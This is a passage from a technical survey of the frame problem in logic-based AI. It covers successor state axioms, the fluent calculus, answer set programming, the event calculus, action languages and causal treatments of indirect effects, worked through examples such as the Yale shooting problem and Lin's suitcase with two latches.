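Take the question of whether Fred is alive after loading, waiting and shooting, which is Alive(S3).

1. The last action is Shoot, so Alive(S3) becomes Alive(S2) ∧ ¬Loaded(S2). Fred survives the shot only if he is alive and the gun is empty.
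2. The action before that is Wait, which changes neither fluent, so the formula becomes Alive(S1) ∧ ¬Loaded(S1).
3. The first action is Load, which always makes Loaded true. The formula becomes Alive(S0) ∧ ¬True, which is false.

Fred therefore cannot be alive in S3, whatever is true in S0. If the plan is only to wait and shoot, without loading the gun, regression ends with Alive(S0) ∧ ¬Loaded(S0). An ordinary theorem prover can then answer the question using only facts about the initial situation. Reiter's paper proves that regression is complete, so the method does not miss answers that follow from the full theory.

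The description of S0 can be incomplete. Suppose we know only that box B is at b or at c, and the robot then paints a table. Regressing "B is at b or at c" gives the same formula about S0, which we already know to be true. STRIPS could lose this information, and the frame default could not carry it forward.

### When the solution works

Reiter's subtitle describes his method as "a simple solution (sometimes)". The method works only if the author can give exact conditions for every change.

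This is impossible for a nondeterministic action such as tossing a coin, because the situation before the toss doesn't determine how the coin lands. We can't put a = Toss into both γ+ and γ− for Heads, since the two effect axioms would contradict each other. Nir Friedman and Craig Boutilier designed a logic for such actions that drew on Reiter's approach, but they had to give up some of its main ideas because uncertain effects can be correlated. For example, a toss may decide both which side of the coin shows and who wins a bet. Reiter's approach describes each fluent separately, which leaves out this correlation.

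Indirect effects also cause difficulties. Suppose we add a fluent Walking and the constraint that Fred can walk only if he is alive. If γ− for Walking lists only the action of stopping, the axiom implies that Fred is still walking after the fatal shot, which contradicts the constraint. We have to either add shooting with a loaded gun to γ− by hand or use a program that compiles such constraints into the successor state axioms.

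The theory must also include every action that takes place. Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) list hidden outside actions and simultaneous actions among what the basic situation calculus cannot handle. If the only action in the theory is waiting, finding a parked car gone contradicts the axioms, as it did for PMON.

Explanation closure requires less than a successor state axiom, because we can list the actions that may change a fluent without stating exactly when they do. Schubert illustrated this with a robot that goes up to one of two adjacent windows. Whether it ends up next to the other window too depends on where it stops. A successor state axiom would have to specify exactly when this happens, perhaps with a detailed geometric model of the room. Schubert's closure axiom implies only that if the robot comes to be next to an object, it has gone up to something not far from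 that object. We can then prove that the robot is not next to a distant door, but not whether it is next to the second window. Schubert pointed out that assuming it is not next to that window could be dangerous if the blinds are open and a sniper is waiting across the street.

### The completeness assumption

Circumscription and default logic build the assumption that nothing changes without a reason into the logic itself. With successor state axioms, the person writing the axioms makes this assumption when deciding that the lists of causes are complete. That decision is then stated as an ordinary axiom, so a new fact that contradicts it makes the theory inconsistent rather than causing the axiom to be withdrawn.

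Consider the colour of a block when the only way to change it is painting:

Colour(x,c,do(a,s)) ↔ a = Paint(x,c) ∨ (Colour(x,c,s) ∧ ¬∃d (d ≠ c ∧ a = Paint(x,d)))

Suppose we later discover that moving a block into a pot of blue paint turns it blue. With circumscription, we only had to add this effect and a sentence cancelling inertia. Here, adding the effect makes the theory inconsistent, because the axiom implies that a red block moved into the pot stays red and is not blue. We have to rewrite the axiom so that moving a block into the pot makes Blue true and every other colour false.

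If we keep the original effect axioms, a program can regenerate the successor state axioms whenever we add an effect axiom. Reasoning from each set of successor state axioms is monotonic, but generating the set from effect axioms is not, because a new effect axiom can remove conclusions that followed from the previous set.

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, showed that this step corresponds to a form of circumscription. Her own procedure for generating such axioms depended on "a loose appeal to a completeness assumption", and she wanted an independent justification for it. For each situation s separately, her circumscription fixes the values of all fluents in s, lets their values in do(a,s) vary, and minimises the changes between the two.

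This avoids the Yale shooting problem because the method doesn't compare changes at different times. When the wait begins, the gun is loaded and Fred is alive. Nothing causes the gun to unload during the wait, so minimisation removes that change, even though keeping it would prevent Fred's death later. McIlraith proved that if there are no state constraints, and no action makes a fluent both true and false, the minimal models agree with Reiter's axioms in every situation that possible actions can lead to. Under these conditions, writing successor state axioms amounts to doing the minimisation in advance.

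The completeness assumption is more plausible in some domains than others. McIlraith considered it reasonable for industrial equipment, which has a fixed number of parts and operates in a controlled environment. Her main example was the water supply of a power plant, with a pump, a boiler and a power supply.

It often fails in the world at large. One of Schubert's axioms states that an object leaves its place only if the robot walks and the object is either the robot itself or something it is carrying. Taken literally, this implies that nothing anywhere moves while the robot is picking up a box. We could restrict the axiom to larger objects in the same room, but Schubert knew of no general way to choose such restrictions, since even a distant agent may be able to affect an object. He thought the ultimate limitation of his approach might be the lack of a uniform method for deciding which agents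 can affect which fluents.

Listing more causes doesn't necessarily help. If money can leave your pocket only when you spend it, you can prove that you will still have the bus fare after waiting at the stop. If we add loss and theft to the list, the proof fails, because either could happen while you wait. Schubert thought probabilities were the most promising remedy. A penny on the pavement is much more likely than a dollar bill to still be there a day later, and people know roughly why. They expect a telephone to stay where it is because telephones rarely move, whereas a default rule leads to the same conclusion only because no information contradicts it.

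### The fluent calculus

Successor state axioms reduce the number of axioms we have to write, but they don't by themselves reduce the amount of computation. If the robot moves blocks 1,000 times and we ask for the colour of block A, regression has to go back through all 1,000 moves. If we also ask for the colour of block B, regression has to take that query back through the same moves.

Schubert showed that a program could often avoid this work by looking up the most recent value of a fluent, as STRIPS does. For a robot that can pick up, put down, drop, paint and dye objects, he used a table to record each new fact about what the robot was holding. The latest entry for an object gives its current status, and the average time to find it does not depend on the plan's length. Schubert proved that this method gives exactly the answers about holding that follow from the axioms. For other fluents,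 the program can use the closure axioms to find the facts that an action might have changed, and mark as questionable any that it cannot settle. This gives the "sleeping dog" strategy a logical justification that STRIPS lacked.

In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) built the solution into the axioms themselves. The fluent calculus treats a whole state as an object that sentences can describe. State(s) is the collection of all fluents that are true in situation s, joined in any order by the symbol ∘. A state update axiom relates the whole state before an action to the whole state after it.

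Thielscher's example is a murder. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. According to a witness, he had no chance to poison the tea beforehand. We want to prove that the milk was poisoned. What we know about the initial state is

State(S0) = Alive(Nephew) ∘ Alive(Aunt) ∘ z

where z stands for everything else that is true, and does not include Poisoned(Tea). Pouring a poisoned liquid x into an unpoisoned liquid y adds one fluent to the state:

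State(do(Mix(p,x,y),s)) = State(s) ∘ Poisoned(y)

Drinking poison removes one. If p is alive and x is poisoned, then

State(do(Drink(p,x),s)) ∘ Alive(p) = State(s)

The old state consists of the new state plus Alive(p). Another axiom prevents a state from containing the same fluent twice, so the new state does not contain Alive(p). In all other cases, neither action changes the state.

If the milk is poisoned, the state after the pouring is Alive(Nephew) ∘ Alive(Aunt) ∘ Poisoned(Tea) ∘ z, and drinking the tea removes Alive(Aunt). If the milk is not poisoned, neither action changes the state, so the aunt is still alive. Since she is dead, the milk was poisoned.

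The fact that the nephew is alive carries over together with everything in z, without a separate step for each fluent. This works even though we don't know what z contains. An earlier method used one successor state axiom for each action instead of one for each fluent. It could also update everything at once, but only if we had a complete description of the initial situation.

Thielscher gave a mechanical procedure for turning effect axioms into state update axioms, and proved that the result is essentially equivalent to Reiter's axioms. For the action of shooting, the procedure produces four cases, one of which is contradictory. In the other three, firing an empty gun changes nothing, firing a loaded gun at a dead victim only empties the gun, and firing a loaded gun at a living victim empties the gun and kills the victim.

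The number of axioms can grow exponentially with the number of effects, because the procedure covers every combination of effects. With four effects per action, each action may need up to 16 axioms, for a total of up to 800 for the household robot. Thielscher considered this acceptable because most actions have few effects. The procedure also excludes actions with an unlimited number of effects, such as a bomb that destroys everything nearby. An update axiom can still describe the explosion, but it defines the list of destroyed objects only indirectly, so the program needs more computation at that step.

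The fluent calculus can describe a coin toss with an "or" between two possible new states, so it doesn't need an exact condition for heads. But it still depends on the completeness assumption, which Thielscher considered fundamental to any solution of the frame problem. A theorem prover also needs extra computation to recognise that two states are equal when they list the same fluents in a different order. The fluent calculus saves the most computation when many facts have to persist through many actions. If a proof uses each fact only in the situation where it first becomes known, the fluent calculus makes the proof take more computation. Thielscher left open which problems it would solve faster overall, and by how much.

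## Inertia as a rule in logic programs

Whoever writes successor state axioms must be able to state exactly when each fluent changes. A separate line of research returned to the frame default, Reiter's rule that a fact stays true after an action if it is consistent to assume so. Reiter published it in 1980 without trying it on an example, and after the Yale shooting problem most researchers believed it did not work. Work on Prolog, a programming language that Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel first implemented in 1972 to process natural language, revived the rule.

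### Negation as failure

A Prolog program consists of rules, each with a head on the left of an arrow and a body on the right. The head follows if everything in the body does. A rule without a body is a fact. For example:

Bird(Tweety)

Flies(x) ← Bird(x), not Penguin(x)

To find out whether Tweety flies, Prolog tries to prove that she is a penguin. The attempt fails because no rule has Penguin in its head, so Prolog treats "not Penguin(Tweety)" as true and concludes that she flies. Programmers call this negation as failure. First-order logic would instead require a proof that Tweety is not a penguin. If we add the fact Penguin(Tweety), Prolog no longer concludes that she flies.

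The direction of the arrow in a rule affects what a logic program derives. In classical logic, "birds that are not penguins fly" is equivalent to "birds that don't fly are penguins". But if we write the rule as Penguin(x) ← Bird(x), not Flies(x), Prolog derives that Tweety is a penguin, because it cannot prove that she flies. Lifschitz gives a similar pair of classically equivalent formulas that lead to different answers in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*.

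### Stable models

Negation as failure is a procedure, and logicians wanted a definition of the correct answers that did not depend on how Prolog searches for them. Several people found essentially the same definition in 1987 and 1988. One was the philosopher Kit Fine, who looked for a "happy hypothesis", a guess about which statements are false that the rules then confirm. The standard version comes from Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988). Let M be a guess at the set of true atoms, and test it as follows:

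1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not B" for some B in M.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. Collect everything that the resulting rules yield.

If the result is M itself, M is a stable model. For Tweety, suppose we guess that she is a bird and flies. The guess does not include Penguin(Tweety), so the rule becomes Flies(Tweety) ← Bird(Tweety), and the program yields the same set. If we guess that she is a bird and a penguin, step 1 deletes the rule, and the program yields only Bird(Tweety). Nothing supports her being a penguin, so this guess is not stable. The test works the same way as Reiter's test for an extension.

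Some programs, such as the single rule p ← not p, have no stable model. Others have several, such as the two rules p ← not q and q ← not p, whose stable models are {p} and {q}. Gelfond and Lifschitz applied their definition only to programs with exactly one stable model, since they saw no reasonable way to choose between {p} and {q}.

Gelfond and Lifschitz later added a second kind of negation to logic programs. "not Loaded" holds when the program has no way to derive Loaded, whereas "¬Loaded" holds only if the program derives ¬Loaded itself. The stable models of programs with both kinds are usually called answer sets.

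### Fred in a logic program

With both kinds of negation, two rules express inertia:

Holds(f,do(a,s)) ← Holds(f,s), not ¬Holds(f,do(a,s))

¬Holds(f,do(a,s)) ← ¬Holds(f,s), not Holds(f,do(a,s))

A true fluent stays true unless the program shows that it has become false, and a false fluent stays false unless the program shows that it has become true. For the Yale shooting, we add four more rules:

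Holds(Alive,S0)

¬Holds(Loaded,S0)

Holds(Loaded,do(Load,s))

¬Holds(Alive,do(Shoot,s)) ← Holds(Loaded,s)

As before, S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. Suppose we guess that the gun is loaded from S1 onwards and that Fred is alive until S2 and dead in S3. The guess does not contain ¬Loaded in S2, so for the wait, the first inertia rule becomes "if the gun is loaded in S1, it is loaded in S2". Loading makes the gun loaded in S1, so by this rule it is loaded in S2, and the shooting rule then gives ¬Alive in S3. Step 1 has deleted the rule that would keep Fred alive through the shot, because the guess contains ¬Alive in S3. The other facts also match the guess, so the guess is an answer set.

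Now suppose we guess that the gun unloads during the wait and Fred survives. The guess contains ¬Loaded in S2, so step 1 deletes the rule that would keep the gun loaded. For the guess to succeed, a remaining rule must yield ¬Loaded in S2. Only the second inertia rule could do this, but it requires the gun to be unloaded in S1, when it was loaded. The program therefore does not yield ¬Loaded in S2, and the guess fails.

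The program has only one answer set, in which Fred dies. *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance* reports the same outcome for a version in which the shot also empties the gun.

### What Hanks and McDermott had tested

Hanks and McDermott had reported that default logic failed on this example. Lifschitz (2015), in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that they did not test Reiter's frame default. They kept the law of inertia as an ordinary implication with the predicate Ab, and added a default for assuming that things are not abnormal:

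: ¬Ab(f,a,s) / ¬Ab(f,a,s)

Hanks and McDermott also wrote the effect of shooting as an implication. Classical logic allows a reasoner to use it in reverse and infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded. The frame default has the same difficulty when the theory contains that implication, so replacing only their default would not have been enough.

The remedy is to write the effect as a rule of inference that works in only one direction, from Loaded(s) to ¬Alive(do(Shoot,s)). Lifschitz (2002), in *Answer set programming and plan generation*, credits this choice to a 1997 paper by Hudson Turner. In a logic program this is the only option, because the implication cannot be written there. The table gives the result for each combination.

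| How the theory expresses inertia | How it expresses the effect of shooting | Does it follow that Fred dies? |
|---|---|---|
| Default about Ab (Hanks and McDermott) | Implication | No |
| Frame default | Implication | No |
| Default about Ab | One-way rule | Yes |
| Frame default | One-way rule | Yes |

Hanks and McDermott therefore found a fault in theories that state effects in the usual way, as implications. But they were wrong to conclude that default logic was inherently unable to represent the example.

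In Lifschitz's account, 1987 was the low point for the frame default. Nobody had used it to describe a particular domain, and no software existed for default logic. The related idea of minimising change had failed, and explanation closure seemed to make defaults unnecessary. But that year, Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux showed that a Prolog rule can be read as a default. The ordinary conditions in its body are the prerequisite, each "not B" is a justification ¬B, and the head is the consequent. Prolog systems had therefore partly implemented default logic since before Reiter published it, although nobody had thought to use them that way.

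Prolog can handle only some of these programs. Given p ← not q and q ← not p, it loops until it runs out of memory. In the late 1990s, researchers built answer set solvers, such as smodels and DLV, which find all the answer sets of a program. A solver replaces the variables with names of particular things, then searches with methods from satisfiability solvers, which look for truth values that make a propositional formula true. Lifschitz, who helped invent answer sets, considered the frame default "fully exonerated" by 2001. This is a participant's account, but anyone can check the shooting result by hand.

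### Planning with answer sets

Gelfond and Lifschitz set aside programs with several stable models in 1988, but answer set programming uses them. A programmer writes a program whose answer sets are the solutions to a problem, and a solver finds them.

In Lifschitz's 2002 example, a robot with two grippers must rearrange three stacks of two blocks into two stacks of three. Part of the program allows any choice of up to two moves at each of three time steps. An effect rule and an inertia rule determine where the blocks are after each step. The remaining rules are constraints, which have an empty head and discard any answer set that satisfies their body. They rule out plans that move a covered block, put a block on one that is being moved, or fail to reach the goal. The solver smodels found a plan with two moves at each step in about a third of a second. Programs of this kind use numbered time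 steps instead of *do*, which would generate infinitely many situations.

Constraints also let us reason from effects to causes. In the murder mystery, where Fred is dead after a shot and a wait, we do not know whether the gun was loaded. We therefore write two rules that generate both possibilities:

Holds(Loaded,S0) ← not ¬Holds(Loaded,S0)

¬Holds(Loaded,S0) ← not Holds(Loaded,S0)

The program has one answer set in which the gun was loaded and Fred dies, and another in which it was unloaded and he lives. A constraint that Fred must be dead after the wait removes the second, so we conclude that the gun was loaded. Adding his death as a fact instead would be wrong, because it would block inertia during the wait. Fred could then survive an unloaded gun and die during the wait without a cause.

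With the same method, the frame default can carry forward the information that box B is at b or at c, which it cannot do alone. If the program generates an answer set for each location, inertia preserves the location in each, so "B is at b or at c" remains true in both.

The best-documented early application is the RCS Advisor, which Monica Nogueira and colleagues described in 2001. The Reaction Control System manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in orbit, and the Advisor checked whether it could still do so after several parts had failed. One of the Advisor's rules applies the frame default to wires, so a wire keeps its signal unless the program shows that the signal has changed. Texas Tech University and the company United Space Alliance developed the Advisor, according to Lifschitz's *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* (2012). The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) covers two and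 a half decades of such planning systems and attributes much of their progress to faster solvers.

### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published another way to express inertia in logic programs, the event calculus, in 1986. The situation calculus can compare many hypothetical sequences of actions, whereas the event calculus describes what happens along a single line of time. It uses these predicates:

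- Happens(a,t): event a happens at time t.
- Initiates(a,f,t): if a happens at t, it makes fluent f true.
- Terminates(a,f,t): if a happens at t, it makes f false.
- Clipped(t1,f,t2): some event between t1 and t2 makes f false.

In a simplified version of the calculus, inertia takes one rule, with a second rule to define Clipped:

HoldsAt(f,t2) ← Happens(a,t1), Initiates(a,f,t1), t1 < t2, not Clipped(t1,f,t2)

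Clipped(t1,f,t2) ← Happens(a,t), Terminates(a,f,t), t1 < t, t < t2

A fluent is true if an earlier event made it true and no event since then has made it false. A similar rule covers fluents that are true from the start. If somebody loads the gun at time 1 and shoots at time 3, the gun is still loaded at time 3 because no event in between terminates Loaded, so the shot terminates Alive. The wait between loading and shooting does not need to be represented as an event.

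Murray Shanahan's 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem* puts the event calculus into classical logic, with circumscription in place of negation as failure. To avoid the Yale shooting problem, Shanahan divides the axioms into parts and minimises each part separately:

1. Take only the axioms about effects, and minimise Initiates and Terminates. The shot then terminates Alive exactly when the gun is loaded, and no other event terminates anything.
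2. Take only the list of events, and minimise Happens. Nothing then happens except the loading and the shot.
3. Add the inertia axiom to the results, without minimising anything further.

The original minimisation included the law of inertia, which connects the gun's state at one time with its state at the next, so it could replace an exception at the shot with one during the wait. Shanahan's method adds inertia only after minimisation has ruled out any event that unloads the gun. For effect axioms of this simple kind, the circumscription also reduces to first-order logic. If we later learn that somebody unloaded the gun at time 2, we add that event and its effect and minimise again, and Fred survives.

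Time in the event calculus can be a real number, so the calculus can also describe continuous change. Suppose somebody turns on a tap at time 10, and the water in the sink rises 2 cm a minute. Inertia would keep the water at its old level, so Shanahan releases the level from inertia while the tap is on and uses a formula for its trajectory. At time 15, the water is 10 cm higher. An axiom can also state that an overflow happens when the water reaches the rim, so nobody has to calculate the time in advance.

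### Action languages

An action language is a short notation for the effects of actions. Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced a language called A in the early 1990s. In A, the shooting needs only two statements about effects:

Load causes Loaded

Shoot causes ¬Alive if Loaded

These statements define a transition system, a diagram with a point for each state and arrows showing where each action leads. Alive and Loaded give four states. The arrow for Shoot leads from [alive, loaded] to [dead, loaded], and from [alive, unloaded] back to the same state. The definition of A keeps every fluent unchanged unless a "causes" statement changes it, so a description written in A needs no separate inertia rules.

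Gelfond and Lifschitz also defined a translation from A into logic programs. The diagram defines the meaning of the statements independently of the program, so one can check the program's conclusions against it. They proved that every conclusion is correct for consistent descriptions that meet a restriction on how the effects are written. The program can miss some conclusions that follow from the description. Sandewall had wanted proofs of this kind instead of tests on individual examples.

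*Representing Concurrent Actions in Extended Logic Programming* (Baral and Gelfond, 1993) extends the language A and its translation to actions that happen at the same time. Actions performed together can have different effects from the same actions performed in sequence. In an example that Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues take from Thielscher, lifting both sides of a table at once differs from lifting one side and then the other, which could spill a glass of water on the table.

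In the language C, which Enrico Giunchiglia and Lifschitz published in 1998, inertia is no longer automatic. The user declares which fluents are inertial, so a door with a spring can close by itself unless somebody holds it open. C grew out of work on causation that included McCain's dissertation *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions* (1997), whose theories cover simultaneous actions, nondeterminism and things that change by themselves. C's successor, C+, also has fluents with more than two values. Both languages use causal laws to derive indirect effects.

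A nondeterministic action can lead from one state to more than one next state. For example, tossing a coin that shows heads can leave it on heads or turn it over to tails. Logic programs can express this with two rules. After a toss, the coin shows heads if the program cannot derive that it landed on tails, and tails if the program cannot derive that it landed on heads. Each outcome gives an answer set, so the coin can turn over, which Baker's method had ruled out.

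### What "solved" means

Yang (2014), in *Representing Actions in Logic-Based Languages*, states that nonmonotonic formalisms such as answer set programs have solved the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the slightly weaker claim that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved", with several solutions adequate for logic-based AI. It also says that a full solution must handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects.

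The claim is about how to describe actions and their effects, which is the representational problem that McCarthy and Hayes posed in 1969, and it seems justified for that problem. Someone who knows which actions can occur and what they do can write down the effects, add one or two general rules, and get the right conclusions about everything that stays the same. For the household robot, two inertia rules replace the 10,000 frame axioms.

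Even with correct inertia rules, a program can give a wrong answer, or none, if its author leaves out a possible cause of change. Kautz's car, for example, is in the parking lot at time 1 and gone at time 1000. If we add its absence as a fact, the program's only answer set has the car disappear at time 1000, the last possible moment, just as chronological minimisation did. If we write the absence as a constraint, the program has no answer set, because nothing in it can move the car. To get the right answer, we have to add a rule that a thief may take the car at any step. The program then has 999 answer sets, one for each time from 2 to 1000 at which the car could have disappeared.

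The claim also does not cover the amount of computation. An answer set solver has to replace the variables in the inertia rules with particular fluents and times. For 200 fluents and 1,000 time steps, the two inertia rules can become 400,000 rules before the search begins.

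## Indirect effects and the need for causal direction

Solutions to the frame problem start from a list of what each action changes, but for many everyday actions nobody could finish the list. In an example that Thielscher gave in *Ramification and Causality* (1997), someone flips a switch and a lamp goes out. In the dark, somebody runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and activates the fire alarm. The only direct effect of flipping the switch is that the switch changes position. The ramification problem is how to derive the other changes without listing them. (Thielscher suggested that a single step should cover whatever happens until someone could intervene, for instance by catching the chair.)

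Listing indirect effects by hand quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a main switch controls ten circuits, each with its own switch and bulb. If each action description must list all the action's changes, as in STRIPS, operating the main switch needs a separate description for each combination of the eleven switches' positions, or 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 in total. Anyone who later adds a dependency, such as a fan that runs whenever a certain bulb is on, may have to rewrite all of them.

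### State constraints and minimal change

Many indirect effects follow from general facts about a domain. For example, an object is never in two places at once, and a windowless room is stuffy if and only if all its ventilation ducts are blocked. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith, who gave both examples, proposed in 1988 to write such facts as state constraints and derive indirect effects from them. If somebody blocks the last open duct, the constraint implies that the room becomes stuffy, so the axioms about blocking ducts do not have to mention stuffiness.

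But this conflicts with inertia, as did the constraint that Fred can walk only if he is alive. No effect axiom lists stuffiness as an effect of blocking a duct, so inertia implies that the air stays fresh. We therefore need a weaker form of inertia that allows the changes a constraint requires but still implies that the furniture stays where it was.

The natural answer is to choose the next state that satisfies the constraints with the least change. Marianne Winslett gave a definition of this kind in 1988. A state is a possible result of an action if it meets two conditions:

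1. The direct effects of the action and all the state constraints are true in it.
2. No other state that meets condition 1 differs from the old state in fewer fluents.

"Fewer" again refers to set inclusion. For the stuffy room, the definition gives the expected result as long as the ducts have to stay blocked. Problems arise when a constraint connects several fluents and any of them could change.

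Fangzhen Lin's standard example is a suitcase with two latches, which is open whenever both latches are up:

Up1 ∧ Up2 → Open

At first, latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the suitcase is closed. Somebody then raises latch 2. There are four states in which latch 2 is up.

| Latch 1 | Suitcase | Satisfies the constraint? | What has changed | Possible result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Closed | No | Up2 | No |
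| Up | Open | Yes | Up2, Open | Yes |
| Down | Closed | Yes | Up2, Up1 | Yes |
| Down | Open | Yes | Up2, Up1, Open | No |

The state in the last row involves more changes than necessary. The two states in the middle each involve one change besides the direct effect, and neither set of changes contains the other, so both are possible results. Either the suitcase opens, or latch 1 drops by itself and the suitcase stays closed, so we can't draw the intended conclusion that it opens.

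### Why the constraint cannot decide

We can also write the constraint as

Up2 ∧ ¬Open → ¬Up1

In classical logic, both formulas are true in exactly the same states. If we know that latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed, we can correctly conclude that latch 1 is down. As Thielscher points out, this inference is about what holds in a state, not about what causes what. Raising a latch can open the suitcase, but keeping the suitcase closed does not pull a latch down.

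Adding more constraints would not help, because the suitcase can be closed with latch 1 down and latch 2 up, as it is when somebody has raised only latch 2. The theory should exclude reaching that state by raising latch 2 while latch 1 is up, but a state constraint does not refer to how a state came about. Ginsberg and Smith had already noticed that their method could produce unintended changes of this kind, but offered no solution.

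### Exempting some fluents from inertia

An early remedy treated some fluents as more likely to change than others. In 1990 Lifschitz applied inertia only to certain fluents, which he called the frame, and let their values determine the rest. If a light depends entirely on two switches, we can put the switches in the frame and leave the light out. Each switch then keeps its position unless somebody operates it, and the two positions determine whether the light is on.

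The suitcase needs a different version, because the latches do not completely determine whether it is open. With one latch up, it could be either open or closed, so without inertia it might open when the robot paints a table. Later methods therefore divided fluents into primary and secondary ones. They first minimise changes to primary fluents, then choose among the tied states by minimising changes to secondary fluents. If the latches are primary and Open is secondary, the suitcase opens, because the other result changes an additional primary fluent.

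Thielscher designed an electric circuit to show where such rankings fail. It has three switches, a bulb and a relay, an electromagnet that pulls switch 2 open. Switch 1 connects to the bulb's circuit when it is up and to the relay's circuit when it is down. Writing Sw1 for "switch 1 is up", and Sw2 and Sw3 for "switch 2 is closed" and "switch 3 is closed", the constraints are:

- Sw1 ∧ Sw2 ↔ Light
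- ¬Sw1 ∧ Sw3 ↔ Relay
- Relay → ¬Sw2

At first, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, switch 3 is open, and the bulb and relay are off. The switches should be primary and the bulb and relay secondary. Otherwise, operating one switch could move another instead of turning on the bulb or relay.

Now somebody closes switch 3. The relay should come on and pull switch 2 open, but in another result, switch 1 jumps up, the relay stays off and the bulb lights up.

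| | Relay opens switch 2 | Switch 1 jumps up |
|---|---|---|
| Primary fluents that change | Sw3, Sw2 | Sw3, Sw1 |
| Secondary fluents that change | Relay | Light |

Neither set of primary changes contains the other, so the ranking allows both results. Switch 2 is difficult to classify because it should be primary relative to the bulb, which it controls, but secondary relative to the relay, which controls it.

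We could get the right result by adding a third category, making switch 1 primary, switch 2 and the relay secondary, and the bulb tertiary. But this puts similar switches in different categories, and whoever assigns the categories must first trace how effects spread through the whole circuit. Larger circuits may need still more categories.

In 1995 three papers proposed more direct solutions that represent the direction of causation explicitly. One was by Lin, another was by Norman McCain and Hudson Turner, and the third presented a preliminary form of the method in Thielscher's longer 1997 paper.

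### Lin's predicate for causation

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that constraints about truth values alone are too weak, and added a new predicate to the situation calculus. Caused(p,v,s) means that something, which we need not specify, causes fluent p to have truth value v in situation s. For the suitcase, we write:

- Caused(Up2, True, do(Raise2,s))
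- Holds(Up1,s) ∧ Holds(Up2,s) → Caused(Open, True, s)

The top axiom gives the direct effect of raising latch 2. The other gives the indirect effect, which depends only on the latches and not on which action raised them. We also need axioms stating that a fluent is true if something causes it to be true, and false if something causes it to be false. Inertia then applies to every fluent that nothing causes to have a value:

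¬∃v Caused(f,v,do(a,s)) → (Holds(f,do(a,s)) ↔ Holds(f,s))

This axiom is useless until we know what is *not* caused, so we minimise Caused by circumscription. The minimisation uses only the causal axioms and keeps Holds fixed, and we add inertia afterwards, much as in Shanahan's version of the event calculus. We can then work out what happens when somebody raises latch 2:

1. Nothing causes latch 1 to change, so by inertia it is still up.
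2. The action causes latch 2 to be up.
3. Both latches are up, which causes the suitcase to be open.

The causal rule is still an ordinary implication, so we can use it in reverse to reason from evidence, as before. If the suitcase is closed, then nothing causes it to be open, so the latches are not both up. But this inference never yields Caused(Up1,False,s), and latch 1 cannot drop unless something causes it to.

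In an online discussion of Lin's definition, Peter Grünwald objected that it is unclear what has to happen in the world for a fluent to be "caused" to have a value. If both latches have been up for an hour, the rule still implies that something is causing the suitcase to be open, although nothing is happening to it. The objection is about what the predicate means, and the derivation above does not depend on how we answer it.

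### Causal laws and a test for the next state

McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, made a similar change to the definition of an indirect effect. Earlier work had defined it, roughly, as a change that performing the action *implies*. McCain and Turner replaced "implies" with "causes", and wrote causal laws as rules of inference that work in only one direction. The law for the suitcase is

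Up1 ∧ Up2 ⇒ Open

From Up1 and Up2 we may infer Open, but from Up2 and ¬Open we may not infer ¬Up1. (The one-way rule for the effect of shooting Fred works in the same way.)

To find the possible results of an action, we guess the next state and test it. Let S be the old state, S′ the guess and E the set of direct effects, with each state written as the set of all the facts that are true in it, including negative ones such as ¬Open. The condition is

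S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢<sub>C</sub> L}

Here L stands for a single fact, such as Up1 or ¬Up1, and ⊢<sub>C</sub> means that we can derive it using classical logic and the causal laws C. The set S ∩ S′ contains the facts that are the same before and after the action, which we can take as given because inertia explains them. Together with the direct effects and the causal laws, these facts must yield every fact in S′ and nothing else, so we must derive any fact that has changed.

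For the suitcase, S is {Up1, ¬Up2, ¬Open} and E is {Up2}.

| Guess | Facts that stay the same | What we can derive | Possible result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up1, Up2, Open | Up1 | Up1, Up2, Open | Yes |
| Up1, Up2, ¬Open | Up1, ¬Open | A contradiction | No |
| ¬Up1, Up2, ¬Open | ¬Open | Up2, ¬Open | No |
| ¬Up1, Up2, Open | None | Up2 | No |

The guess in which latch 1 drops fails because we cannot derive ¬Up1. If we replace the causal law with the ordinary constraint, we can derive it, so this guess also passes. McCain and Turner proved that with ordinary constraints, their test gives the same results as Winslett's minimal change. Replacing the constraints with the corresponding causal laws can only remove results. For the suitcase, the unwanted result therefore comes entirely from using the constraint in reverse.

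The test also prevents a subtler mistake in an earlier method by Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg, who also used one-way rules, but only to help decide which state was closest to the old one. Suppose an action puts either water or wine on the table, and we have plenty of water but no wine. By a causal law, if we have no wine, there is none on the table. According to McCain and Turner, Brewka and Hertzberg's method allows a result in which wine is on the table and we have acquired some. This result fails McCain and Turner's test because nothing allows us to derive that we have wine, so the only possible result is that water is on the table.

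McCain and Turner were not fully satisfied with rules of inference, because they thought a causal law should also imply the corresponding constraint. For example, if not being alive causes not walking, then anyone who is walking is alive. A rule of inference is not a sentence and does not imply this. They therefore defined a modal logic in which causal laws are sentences that imply the constraints but still cannot be reversed.

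### Applying causal relationships one at a time

Lin's axioms and McCain and Turner's test both describe the finished next state. Thielscher's method instead constructs it in steps. It first applies the direct effects, even if the resulting state violates a constraint, and then repairs the state with causal relationships of the form

ε causes ρ if Φ

where ε is the triggering effect, ρ is the indirect effect and Φ is a condition. The method keeps track of both the current state and the set of effects that have occurred so far. A causal relationship applies if ε is among those effects, Φ is true in the current state and ρ is false. Applying it makes ρ true and adds ρ to the set of effects. When the state satisfies all the constraints, it is a possible result.

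The suitcase has two causal relationships:

- Up1 causes Open if Up2
- Up2 causes Open if Up1

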